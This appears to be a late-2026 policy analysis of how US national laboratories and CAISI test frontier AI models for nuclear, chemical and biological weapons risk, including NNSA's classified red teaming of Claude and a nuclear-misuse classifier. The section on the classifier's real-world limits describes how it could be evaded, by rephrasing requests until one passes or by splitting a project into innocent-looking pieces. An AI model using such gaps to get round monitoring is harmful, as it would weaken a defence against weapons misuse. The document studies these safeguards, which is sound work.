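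A classified annex was due by September 3, 2026. It could contain a nuclear testing assignment, since officials would classify that sort of subject, but the public has no way to know whether it does.

Trump did not forbid NNSA to test, and NSPM-11 leaves intact agencies' authority under existing law. DOE's undated page on AI and national security still describes NNSA as the government's lead for nuclear and radiological testing. But the president's order to do the work on a schedule and report back has disappeared, at least from public view. An agency that is short of money can more easily postpone work it isn't required to do.

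### What remains in late 2026

The table sets out the division that seems to apply in late 2026.

| Threat | Lead agency | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological | DOE, through NNSA | 2024 DOE-Commerce memorandum (non-binding) |
| Chemical and biological, unclassified | Commerce, through CAISI; DOE also tests | 2024 memorandum; AI Action Plan |
| Chemical and biological, classified | No public lead; DOE performs tests | 2024 memorandum |
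| Cyber, classified | NSA, with Treasury and Homeland Security | Executive Order 14409 |
| Cyber, unclassified | Commerce, through CAISI | 2024 memorandum; AI Action Plan |
| Autonomy and loss of control | Commerce, through CAISI | 2024 memorandum |

Much of the table rests on the DOE-Commerce memorandum, which is probably still in force. The signatories based it on existing statutes, mainly the law that organizes DOE and the laws that govern NIST. They cited Executive Order 14110 only as background, so Trump's revocation of the order did not end the agreement. The phrase "associated guidance" in NSPM-11 probably does not cover the memorandum either, because the departments signed it two months before Biden issued NSM-25.

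There is little direct evidence of whether the 2024 agreement is still in force. Neither department appears to have announced its end, but either could leave by writing to the other, without telling the public. *NIST, DOE Office of Science Sign MOU to Advance AI Efforts* (Bennet, 2026) described the agreement in the present tense in August 2026, which suggests that it was still in force then but does not confirm it.

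Bennet's article was about a different memorandum, between NIST and DOE's Office of Science. NIST says this memorandum covers the use of AI for research in areas such as biotechnology, quantum science and materials. It does not cover testing models for danger, and nothing in NIST's description suggests that it replaces the older agreement.

It is also unclear whether anyone still runs the 2024 agreement day to day. DOE and Commerce each named a coordinator, and the two were to meet at least once a year. DOE chose Helena Fu, then director of its Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies. No public source clearly confirms that this office still exists. DOE could have reassigned the job by notifying Commerce in writing.

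Commerce's coordinator was the director of the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, and that post has become unstable too. Chris Fall held it in May 2026. By November the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

### CAISI moves closer to the White House

CAISI has also changed its name again. On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The center is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, the name used in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

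The center's testing work continues under the new name. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, developed a set of 600 chemistry questions with the center and published the results in October. The best models answered about 67 percent correctly. The government chose chemistry, a subject in which DOE also performs tests, but the partner was a private company, so Commerce can get technical help from outside the laboratories. In November the center asked for public comments on a NIST draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

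The larger change is in who directs the center. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), based on reporting by The Information, described a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center. By November, ABC News reported that the center's staff were answering to the White House.

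This could help or hurt the laboratories. White House officials can settle a dispute between DOE and Commerce, which neither department can do alone. But Cairncross's office handles cybersecurity, and the newest testing program is about hacking, so nuclear and biological testing may get less attention.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six AI companies signed on September 29, does little to clarify the laboratories' position. Its commitments concern how companies supervise themselves, and there is no clear sign that they give the laboratories a role. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up one of the terms as "police yourselves". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

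The officials now reviewing the government's approach do not come from DOE either. Trump named four people to lead the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Clayton and Cairncross run its working group on the Accord, while a defense official is building a system for companies to report incidents. The force has also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers that will cover biosecurity (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It adopted its charter on October 15 and has until mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI, which could include dividing the testing work differently.

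## How has NNSA tested frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk?

NNSA's work with Anthropic on the Claude models appears to be the agency's only testing of frontier models for nuclear risk that has been publicly described in detail. It began in 2024 and led a year later to a classifier for nuclear conversations. Anthropic has explained how it built the classifier and how the classifier performed in a first test, but has not published what NNSA learned about the models.

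### The first tests

According to Anthropic's system cards, its formal partnership with NNSA began in February 2024. The red teaming seems to have started that April with Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released the month before. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* made the work public in November. By then the pilot also covered the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run until February 2025.

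NNSA staff tested Claude in a top secret environment, where they could use classified details in their questions. Anthropic believed that no frontier model had been in such an environment before. Amazon Web Services helped prepare Claude for government use. The testers wanted to know whether someone could misuse the model to develop a weapon. Wendin Smith, the NNSA official responsible for counterterrorism and counterproliferation, told Axios that the tests covered radiological as well as nuclear risks.

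Neither NNSA nor Anthropic published how many people tested Claude, how long they spent, or what they compared its answers with. It is also unclear whether the testers had a version without safeguards, which they would have needed to measure what Claude knew.

The public could already use both models, so the pilot probably did not affect the decision to release either one. It was more useful as practice for NNSA, which learned how to get a company's model into a classified system and prompt it there. NNSA would need to do this much faster to test a model before release. Anthropic withheld the findings but told Axios that it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organizations so they could run their own tests.

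### From red teaming to a classifier

After about a year of red teaming, the partners began to work on monitoring as well as testing. Anthropic describes the process in roughly these steps:

1. NNSA drew on its red teaming to write a list of risk indicators. These are signs that distinguish a potentially concerning conversation about weapons development from a harmless one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it.
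2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier that labels conversations in real time, much as a spam filter labels email.
3. Anthropic generated hundreds of synthetic prompts, some concerning and some harmless, and recorded the right label for each.
4. It ran the classifier on the prompts and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the classifier's scores matched the expected labels.
5. Anthropic refined the classifier using NNSA's feedback and went through the cycle again.

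NNSA could share the indicators because a list of warning signs reveals much less than an answer key. Similarly, an airport can tell its check-in staff which behavior to report without telling them what the police know about a smuggling ring. The list would still help someone avoid detection, which is a good reason not to publish it, but outsiders cannot judge whether an unpublished list covers the right subjects.

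NNSA supplied the indicators and the example prompts and also checked the results, so a high score shows that the classifier's judgments match NNSA's view of what a concerning conversation looks like. If NNSA's experts overlooked some route to a weapon, the test prompts probably left it out too, and the omission would not lower the score.

Anthropic also does not say whether the final figures came from new prompts. Testing the classifier on prompts already used to improve it would inflate the results.

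### What the test figures mean

Anthropic announced in August 2025 that the classifier had detected 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2 percent of all the prompts correctly.

The classifier missed 5.2 percent of the harmful prompts. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) first described the 5.2 percent as harmless conversations that the classifier had labeled harmful, then corrected the story. The difference matters because a miss means that someone looking for weapons advice goes unnoticed, while a false alarm puts a physics student or a hospital technician under suspicion.

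The three figures also show what the test set contained. Every error was a miss, so the overall error rate of 3.8 percent must equal the miss rate of 5.2 percent multiplied by the share of prompts that were harmful:

harmful share = 3.8 ÷ 5.2 ≈ 73 percent

Allowing for rounding in the published figures, the share was between 71 and 75 percent.

Anthropic did not give exact counts, but FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons* reported that there were more than 300 synthetic prompts. One combination that fits is 316 prompts, of which 231 were harmful and 85 harmless, with 12 of the harmful ones missed. **These counts are a reconstruction for illustration, not published data.**

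Based on these numbers, the 95 percent interval for the detection rate is about 91 to 97 percent, so the test measured detection fairly well, at least for prompts like the ones it used.

The evidence about false alarms is much weaker because it comes from only 85 prompts. A classifier that wrongly flags a fraction *f* of harmless conversations has a (1 − *f*)⁸⁵ chance of getting 85 independent ones right, which falls to 5 percent when *f* is about 3.5 percent. Zero errors therefore rule out a false-alarm rate above roughly 3.5 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence, but not lower rates. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless conversations would still have a 43 percent chance of making no errors.

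Even a low false-alarm rate matters because almost all real conversations are harmless. Suppose Claude's users have a million conversations that touch on nuclear subjects, and 100 of them are concerning. The classifier would find about 95 of the 100. The table shows how many false alarms it would also raise, and how large a test would be needed to rule out a higher rate.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per million conversations | Share of flags that are genuine | Harmless test prompts needed, with no errors |
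|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | about 35,000 | 0.3% | 85 |
| 1% | about 10,000 | 0.9% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 9% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 49% | about 30,000 |

The published result is compatible with every row. About half of the classifier's flags might be genuine, or almost none of them.

The 96.2 percent accuracy figure is not much help either, because it depends on the mix of prompts. A program that labeled everything harmless would score about 27 percent on Anthropic's test but 99.99 percent on the hypothetical million conversations.

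Anthropic had a good reason to include so many harmful prompts in the test. If these had been as rare as they are in real life, Anthropic would have needed an enormous test set to measure detection. It called the testing preliminary, but also wrote that the result suggested the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. A few dozen harmless prompts are too few to support that conclusion. A larger harmless set should be fairly easy to produce, since questions about reactor coursework or cancer treatment contain no secrets.

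### The classifier on real conversations

By the time of the announcement, Anthropic was running the classifier on some of Claude's traffic as an experimental addition to its other safeguards. Real conversations were more varied than the synthetic ones. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about those events.

A second system, which Anthropic calls hierarchical summarization, corrected these mistakes by reviewing several flagged conversations together. The added context showed that people were discussing the news. Some false alarms therefore occurred on real traffic, but Anthropic did not publish the rate.

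A second stage of review reduces the effect of false alarms in the first. If the classifier wrongly flagged 10,000 conversations and the review cleared 99 percent of them, only 100 would remain. But if the review also wrongly cleared one in ten of the genuine cases it received, the overall detection rate would fall from about 95 percent to about 85 percent. Anthropic has not published error rates for this stage, so the performance of the whole system is unknown.

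There is also little evidence of real detections. Anthropic gave one example, in which the classifier flagged deliberately concerning prompts from some of the company's own red teamers, who were testing Claude and did not know about the classifier. This is better evidence than a test by the people who built the classifier, because the red teamers did not write their prompts with it in mind. But Anthropic did not say how many prompts they used or how many got through. It also did not describe a case of an ordinary user trying to develop a weapon. There may have been none, or Anthropic may have had reasons to keep such a case private.

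The detection rate in the test also overstates the protection in practice:

- **Coverage.** The classifier could not flag conversations it did not see. If it covered a random tenth of the traffic, it would catch fewer than one in ten concerning conversations.
- **Deliberate evasion.** The 5.2 percent miss rate applies to a fixed set of prompts. A determined person can keep rephrasing a request until one version gets through.
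- **Timing.** Anthropic presented the classifier as a way to monitor misuse, and its announcement does not mention blocking answers. A user could have the answer before anyone reviewed the flag.

The classifier's detection score also does not measure what the model can do, since the score could be the same for a model with excellent weapons knowledge and a model with none. Information about the models' capabilities has to come from NNSA's own tests.

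### What Anthropic learns and what it publishes

Anthropic writes in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 that it does not run its own nuclear or radiological evaluations and does not publish NNSA's results. NNSA gives Anthropic only "high-level metrics and guidance", so the company itself knows only part of the results.

Biology takes up about thirteen pages of the same card, which describe the tests and thresholds and give many scores. The section on nuclear and radiological risk is a single paragraph that does not show which versions of Claude NNSA had tested, or whether the agency had examined Opus 4 before its release.

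This gap was significant because Anthropic's standard for deciding how strongly to protect a model included nuclear weapons. A model reached the lower threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It reached the higher threshold if it could substantially help a state weapons program with moderate resources. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the lower threshold, so it applied stricter safeguards as a precaution. It was confident that the model was well short of the higher one.

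The detailed evidence for both judgments was about biology. Anthropic relied on outside partners for nuclear assessments, so NNSA's metrics may have contributed, but readers cannot tell how much. This uncertainty matters most for the higher threshold, because states could gain the most from nuclear advice.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, described the NNSA partnership in nearly the same words and as still under way. But the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, includes chemical and biological evaluations and no section on nuclear risk. Its weapons thresholds also leave out nuclear weapons, as in the Mythos Preview card. Its description of Fable 5's safeguards mentions classifiers for chemical, biological and cyber misuse but not the nuclear classifier, although it does not present the list as complete.

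None of this shows that NNSA stopped testing or that Anthropic switched off the nuclear classifier. Anthropic revised its safety policy between the two cards, which could explain the new layout.

### Doubts from outside experts

Two specialists raised doubts about the project in a 2025 WIRED article. The sharper criticism came from Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group that often criticizes the AI industry. Khlaaf argued that a model is limited by its training data. If Claude was not trained on sensitive nuclear information, a poor performance in NNSA's tests would reflect only that gap and would not show that the testers had asked the right questions. Khlaaf considered a classifier built on such an inconclusive result and on common nuclear knowledge inadequate.

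Anthropic disagreed. It replied that much of its safety work involves building protections in advance, for risks that future models might pose.

Khlaaf is right that a reassuring result would be hard to interpret, because the details that would show how well the testers elicited Claude's abilities are secret.

The argument about training data is less convincing. Phillips, the Princeton student whose case Zhang and Henderson recount, had not seen any secret information when he produced a design that the government classified. A model might do the same, though his example does not show that Claude could in 2024.

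Anthropic's reply also makes sense for a classifier. The classifier is built to detect signs that a user wants help with a weapon, and those signs can be present even if the model can't yet help. A company that waited until it had a dangerous model to start building a classifier would be too late.

NNSA based the indicators on its experience with models from 2024 and early 2025. Newer models can work on their own for long periods, so a user could give them pieces of a project that look innocent separately. The list of indicators may therefore need regular revision, but neither partner has published how often NNSA updates it.

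Khlaaf also questioned whether lightly regulated private companies should have access to sensitive national security information. The partnership reduces this problem by keeping the classified testing in a secure environment and giving Anthropic only broad results and a shareable list. More detailed feedback would help the company fix problems, but it would also reveal more about what NNSA considers sensitive.

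Oliver Stephenson, an AI specialist at the Federation of American Scientists, was more sympathetic. He did not find the models of the time very worrying in most cases, but thought caution was sensible because nobody knew what models would be able to do in five years. He wanted Anthropic to give more detail about the risks it had in mind. That seems fair, since a company could say whether it is mainly worried about a terrorist group or a state program without revealing a test question.

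### Other developers

Anthropic appears to be the only developer that has publicly confirmed that NNSA tested its models for nuclear risk. NNSA may have tested other developers' models in secret, and there are signs that both the agency and other developers are interested in such testing.

In the system card for its o1 model, OpenAI warned that a comprehensive nuclear assessment would require DOE's involvement, and it later repeated the warning for GPT-4.5. After the o1 card, OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* announced a partnership that the company expected to lead to wider safety work, including on nuclear and radiological risks, but did not report a finished test. Los Alamos National Laboratory has worked with OpenAI on AI safety and assessed o1's reasoning, but it does not describe that work as a nuclear evaluation.

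Google's case is more ambiguous. The unnamed outside evaluators who rated Gemini 3 Pro could have come from NNSA or from a private firm.

Anthropic hoped that other companies would at least copy the classifier, and said it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members also include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool.

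That may be true of the software, but the process also depends on NNSA. Another developer would need permission to see the indicators and would have to train and test a classifier on its own systems. Following Anthropic's method fully would also require NNSA's small group of specialists to spend time checking each company's results.

There is no public evidence that any other developer has adopted the classifier. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* describes a program to develop shared threat models, evaluations and safeguards with help from specialists in nuclear security and disarmament, but it does not mention any company using Anthropic's approach. The program also covers attacks on sites that process nuclear or radioactive material, which a classifier for weapons development might miss. The Forum releases material from the program only after careful review, because publications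 could help an attacker, so members may be using the classifier without announcing it.

### The 2026 dispute

On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude without restrictions and wanted assurances that the military would not use the model for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk," a label the government usually reserves for foreign adversaries.

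Trump's order to stop using Anthropic's technology was broad enough to affect NNSA's testing, although the dispute behind it was not about that testing. According to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, most agencies had to stop immediately and the Pentagon had six months, which would mean NNSA did not get the longer period. However, Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, described the six months as applying to agencies generally.

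The laboratories were also customers. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) reported that Claude was available at Lawrence Berkeley and across Lawrence Livermore, which has nearly 10,000 employees. *Can your lab still use Claude?* (Buntz, 2026) found that, a few days after the order, federally funded laboratories were still unsure whether they could keep using it.

An agency can stop using a product and still test it for danger. A ban might make testing more important, since the public and foreign governments could keep using Claude. But the testing requires access to the model, a place to run it and regular contact with the company. An NNSA spokesperson told Salem in early March that DOE was reviewing all its existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology, and did not exempt the safety work.

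Anthropic could keep running the classifier whatever DOE decided, because it already had the software and the indicators. The decision was more likely to affect new red teaming and updates to the indicator list, since both depend on NNSA. Neither DOE nor Anthropic appears to have announced how the review ended or whether NNSA has tested any Claude model since February 2026.

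## What do the laboratories add to biological and chemical testing?

NNSA can test models on nuclear information that people without clearances may not lawfully see. DOE has no such monopoly in biology or chemistry, where it shares the testing with the Commerce Department. Most of the relevant science is in journals and textbooks, and no law automatically classifies new discoveries about viruses. Universities, drug companies and nonprofits also employ experts in these fields.

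The obstacles to building a weapon are different too. Nuclear weapons need plutonium or enriched uranium, but biological threats start from naturally abundant materials and can be grown with common equipment, according to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, by Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues at Los Alamos (2025). They consider practical skill one of the main barriers for a novice. Much of that skill is tacit, which means people learn it through practice and find it hard to write down. A recipe can tell a beginner to knead dough until it is ready, but the beginner still has to learn what ready dough feels like. A test of written answers can miss both this obstacle and any help a model gives in overcoming it.

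The literature on toxic substances is large, but a chemical agent does not multiply as a pathogen does, so an attacker has to make the whole quantity. Advice on large-scale production may therefore matter more than advice on what to make.

### What the laboratories have

Several laboratories work on defenses against biological and chemical weapons. Livermore and Los Alamos developed an air-monitoring system for biological agents that officials used at the 2002 Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City. Livermore's pathogen facility operates at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, and its forensic center has long analyzed samples for the international body that oversees the chemical weapons ban. Los Alamos is strong in pathogen genetics, and its scientists started the database that became GenBank, the main American public collection of genetic sequences.

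Other parts of the government also have this expertise. The laboratories with the highest level of containment belong to organizations outside DOE, including the Army and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The Army's center at Edgewood, Maryland, is the main American site for research with chemical warfare agents.

An ordinary laboratory bench may be more useful for AI testing than a containment room. An uplift trial needs a safe workspace, instruments to check the result, trained observers and a board that reviews research on human subjects, all of which Los Alamos has. Evaluators would need containment only to find out whether a model's advice about a dangerous organism works, and such a test could create a new hazard or look like weapons research to other governments.

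Laboratory staff with clearances can also draw on intelligence about foreign weapons programs, including where those programs got stuck. This could help evaluators choose realistic threats to test for, which is harder for a university biologist who knows the science but not the history of secret programs.

### The Los Alamos trial

In July 2024 Los Alamos and OpenAI announced that they would study whether a model could help people do laboratory work in biology. Los Alamos said that earlier studies had relied on written tasks and text-only models. The new study was to use GPT-4o, which could also handle images and speech, so that participants could show the model what they were doing and ask for advice aloud. In OpenAI's announcement, Nick Generous of Los Alamos said that the laboratory's new AI Risks Technical Assessment Group would lead the work.

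Accounts differed on who would take part. Axios' *OpenAI partners with Los Alamos to study AI in the lab* (2024) described an experiment with someone who might have no skill in molecular biology, while Los Alamos National Laboratory wrote about assessing experts. The trial that Romero-Severson and colleagues published in December 2025 included only novices.

Researchers recruited ten Los Alamos employees with no experience of laboratory biology and randomly divided them into two groups of five. Both groups could use the internet, and one also had o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. The three-day task involved altering a common laboratory bacterium so that it would produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. The task is harmless, but it uses techniques that could also be useful to someone with bad intentions.

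The researchers supplied all the materials and equipment. Participants worked separately under observation and could make two attempts. A mass spectrometer, which identifies molecules by their mass, then showed whether the bacteria had made the right product.

The researchers had dropped the voice and video version after volunteers who tried it found it distracting and usually went back to text. Its instructions also repeatedly included pressing a red button on machines that had none. The text-based o1 seemed to avoid this problem, but some participants complained that its long answers slowed them down.

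| Result | o1 and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Passed day one, first attempt | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Passed day two, first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 4 |
| Passed day three, first attempt | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 |
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Instrument confirmed the product | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Most of the failures came on day two, when the internet-only group fell furthest behind. One person in each group finished all the steps but did not make detectable proinsulin, which a count of completed steps alone would not have shown.

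### How much ten people can show

On the first attempt, the group with o1 did better by 40 percentage points, but with five people in each group, the 95 percent interval runs from about −16 to +73 points. If o1 had made no difference, chance would have produced a gap at least this large in its favor about one time in four. After two attempts the gap was 20 points, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about half the time.

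A larger trial could have shown whether the groups' success rates differed. If the true rates were 60 and 20 percent, a trial with about 25 people per group would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If they were 80 and 60 percent, it would need about 80 people per group for the same chance.

The trial had other problems besides its size. Specialists helped participants who got stuck, sometimes by suggesting how to write another prompt, so the trial did not show what either group could do alone. The task was also fairly easy. Three of the five people without o1 eventually finished, which left little room for the model to help more than the internet did. People who work at a weapons laboratory may also be better than most at following technical instructions, even if they have never handled bacteria.

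Romero-Severson and colleagues present the trial as a pilot and describe the results only as consistent with uplift, and the data support that cautious wording. An earlier summary, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025), was less careful and said the findings showed ways that AI can raise novices' ability to carry out complex experiments.

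The researchers also argue that uplift trials should not aim for statistical significance, because people vary too much and success is too hard to measure. They recommend recording in detail where participants go wrong and how they use the model. They have a point, since observation revealed the imaginary red button, which pass rates would not have explained. Observation also suggested that, as a possible safeguard, a model could refuse to give novices specific instructions for operating common laboratory equipment.

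But an official deciding whether a model is safe to release has to know roughly how much it helps, and detailed notes on ten people cannot show that. The researchers' rule of thumb for sample size is also weak. They suggest dividing one by the chance that an attacker would give up after a failure, so a 1 percent chance would call for at least 100 people in the group with the model. The size of the trial should instead depend on how often the model makes the difference, which is separate from how persistent an attacker is.

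Their most useful proposal is to combine large trials with automated tests. A group of institutions would run one or more big trials to find exactly where a model changes what people can do. They would then recreate those points in text, images and sound to test each new model. This would make sense for the laboratories because bench trials are too slow to repeat for every release. Seventeen months passed between the announcement of the Los Alamos study and the published results, and by then OpenAI had replaced o1 with GPT-5.

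Los Alamos paid for the study from its internal research fund, and OpenAI provided the models and technical help. The laboratory's AI risk group does not appear to have published another uplift trial since.

Other public work on AI and chemistry at the laboratories is mainly about helping scientists. Argonne built ChemGraph, a system that lets people without training in computational chemistry run simulations by describing them in ordinary language. Rock-Torcivia (2026) reports in *Argonne’s ChemGraph opens quantum chemistry to non-experts, tracks AI model performance* that ChemGraph's creators ran 360 evaluations across 13 benchmark experiments and now rank models by measures including accuracy and cost. Argonne's chemists can clearly build and maintain a model test, but this one measures a model's reliability for legitimate research, and a weapons test would need different tasks.

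### Companies and nonprofits that do this work

Outside organizations have published more of this testing than the laboratories have. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet. Participants worked entirely on computers, sometimes for up to 13 hours on one task. According to Scale AI, which worked on the study, the group with models did better on nearly all the tasks and also beat domain experts on several benchmarks.

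These results look much stronger than those from Los Alamos, but they measure written answers rather than laboratory work. A novice can copy a model's correct answer into a form, but at the bench has to notice when a sample looks wrong or when the model describes equipment the lab doesn't have. Uplift in physical work has generally looked smaller so far. The research group Epoch AI concluded that developers' biological evaluations arguably leave out important physical bottlenecks, and that trials with people doing physical work are probably needed to answer the skeptics.

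The laboratories have competitors even for physical experiments. Signature Science, a contractor, offers to follow a model's protocol in its own facilities and report whether the protocol works. OpenAI says it used a start-up, Red Queen Bio, for a later test in which GPT-5 proposed improvements to a standard laboratory procedure over several rounds of real experiments. A developer that wants an answer before its next release may well prefer a supplier it can hire directly.

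Nonprofits also study whether the tests still work. RAND's *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information. The tasks that still do are mostly difficult, and recent models have made most of their gains on them. New hard tasks are therefore valuable, and people who have worked on biological defense should be good at writing them.

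Chemistry has had less attention than biology. *onepot-Bench 0* (2026), from a company that automates chemical experiments, argues that no chemistry benchmark is generally accepted. The government's chemistry benchmark so far is DualChem, the set of 600 questions that Scale AI developed with CAISI.

DualChem focuses on ambiguous requests, where the same procedure could produce a useful material or a harmful one. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level training checked them. FedScoop reported that the roughly 30 models tested were generally about 50 percent accurate. Models often identified a possible harmful use and answered anyway. Answering can be right, since most people who ask about making a protein have good reasons. More worryingly, models were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

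Scale presents DualChem as a way to study how much a novice could gain from a model, but the benchmark scores the model's answers and does not involve novices. Scale does keep the questions private, so developers cannot easily train their models on them. After their February 2025 agreement, CAISI and Scale took about as long to publish DualChem as Los Alamos took for its ten-person trial. Scale has offered to build similar tests in other subjects.

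### How Anthropic rated its 2026 models

OpenAI first applied its "High" biological rating to a model in July 2025, as a precaution, when it released ChatGPT agent. Anthropic's 2026 system cards show in some detail how a developer reaches this kind of judgment. The company now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons:

- **CB-1** covers known weapons. Like the lower threshold that Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4, it concerns significant help to people with a basic technical background.
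- **CB-2** covers new weapons. A model reaches it if it could take the place of one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1. It judged that the model had not reached CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same two ratings in September.

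The strongest evidence for CB-2 came from an exercise on a beneficial task. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an imaginary engineered fungus. Three of the teams included a plant disease specialist, but two of the other three teams beat all of them. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

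Generalists could have taken the top two places by chance, since a random ordering of the six teams would produce that result one time in five. All the teams also had the model, so the exercise could not show how far apart generalists and specialists would have been without it. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five teams, the specialists came out slightly ahead, though graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart.

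Anthropic's June chemical trial had a very small comparison group. Seven chemists with doctorates used Mythos 5, while three had only the internet. Anthropic reported significant uplift but did not publish the size of the difference.

Expert ratings were also inconsistent. Anthropic asked experts to score Mythos 5.1's help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). Two chemistry experts gave it a 3, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it a 0. With only three raters, one expert's opinion or skill at prompting can change the overall result. The laboratories could provide a larger panel of people who have worked on chemical and biological defense.

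In November Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. No plan in the model's exercises had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, an independent review of the system card, agreed with Anthropic but complained that it had not explained what score would have changed its decision. Anthropic released the model to the public as Fable 5.2 with strong biological safeguards, and biomedical researchers can apply for the less restricted Mythos version, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

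A laboratory that tests only a model's capabilities cannot tell whether the developer's safeguards are switched on everywhere. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the company had left its biological weapons classifiers off for 11 months in exchanges with contractors. Anthropic disclosed the lapse in its own risk report.

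The laboratories had no visible part in these ratings. For its chemical and biological tests of Mythos 5, Anthropic credited the consulting firm Deloitte, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, Signature Science, Frontier Design, the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics and the Center for AI Safety. Anthropic does not appear to have named a national laboratory there or in the same part of the Mythos 5.1 card. Laboratory scientists may have been among the unnamed experts, or may have tested the models for CAISI, which doesn't publish most of its results.

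Anthropic acknowledged that it could not check by experiment whether Mythos 5's biological designs would work, a gap the laboratories might help to fill. Dyno partly solved this problem by giving the model 1,000 unpublished variants of the outer shell of a harmless virus used in gene therapy and asking which would assemble correctly. Dyno already had the experimental results, so it could grade the predictions without making anything new.

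Laboratories that study pathogens and toxic chemicals probably have unpublished measurements, including some that a company could not legally or safely collect. *onepot-Bench 0* argues that an ideal chemistry benchmark would use non-public experimental data. DOE would have to choose measurements it could ask about without revealing anything dangerous, and keep the answers from developers.

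## What do the laboratories' supercomputers and testbeds make possible?

A laboratory that grades a model against secret measurements or Restricted Data has to run the model somewhere that protects the questions and answers. DOE owns some of the fastest supercomputers in the world, but most evaluations need only a small fraction of such a machine. Permission to run a company's model on a classified system is often harder to get than computing power.

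### How much computing an evaluation needs

Developers rarely publish the size of their frontier models, so the estimates here rest on assumed round numbers, not published data. Suppose a model has 1 trillion weights and uses 100 billion of them for each token, the fragment of a word in which models read and write. Two rules of thumb then give the amount of calculation:

- To generate a token, a computer does about two calculations for each weight in use, or 200 billion.
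- To train the model on a token, it does about six, or 600 billion.

A modern AI chip has about 100 gigabytes of fast memory and can do roughly a quadrillion (10¹⁵) calculations per second. In practice, it might reach 30 percent of that speed when training and 10 percent when generating text, which would produce about 500 tokens per second. If the model used ten times as many weights per token, all the computing times below would be ten times longer.

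Suppose evaluators query a model through its developer's servers, asking 1,000 questions ten times each, and the model writes 10,000 tokens per attempt, including its reasoning.

1,000 × 10 × 10,000 = 100 million tokens

100 million ÷ 500 per second = 200,000 seconds ≈ 56 chip-hours

The developer's machines do all this work, which would cost $2,500 at an assumed price of $25 per million tokens. The evaluators only send and receive text, about 400 megabytes of it, which a laptop can handle. However, the questions pass through the developer's computers, so they cannot include Restricted Data. If the developer has put a copy of the model in a classified cloud, cleared evaluators can use it from a secure room connected to that cloud.

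**Hosting the weights on a government machine.** Memory is the main constraint here. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up 2 terabytes.

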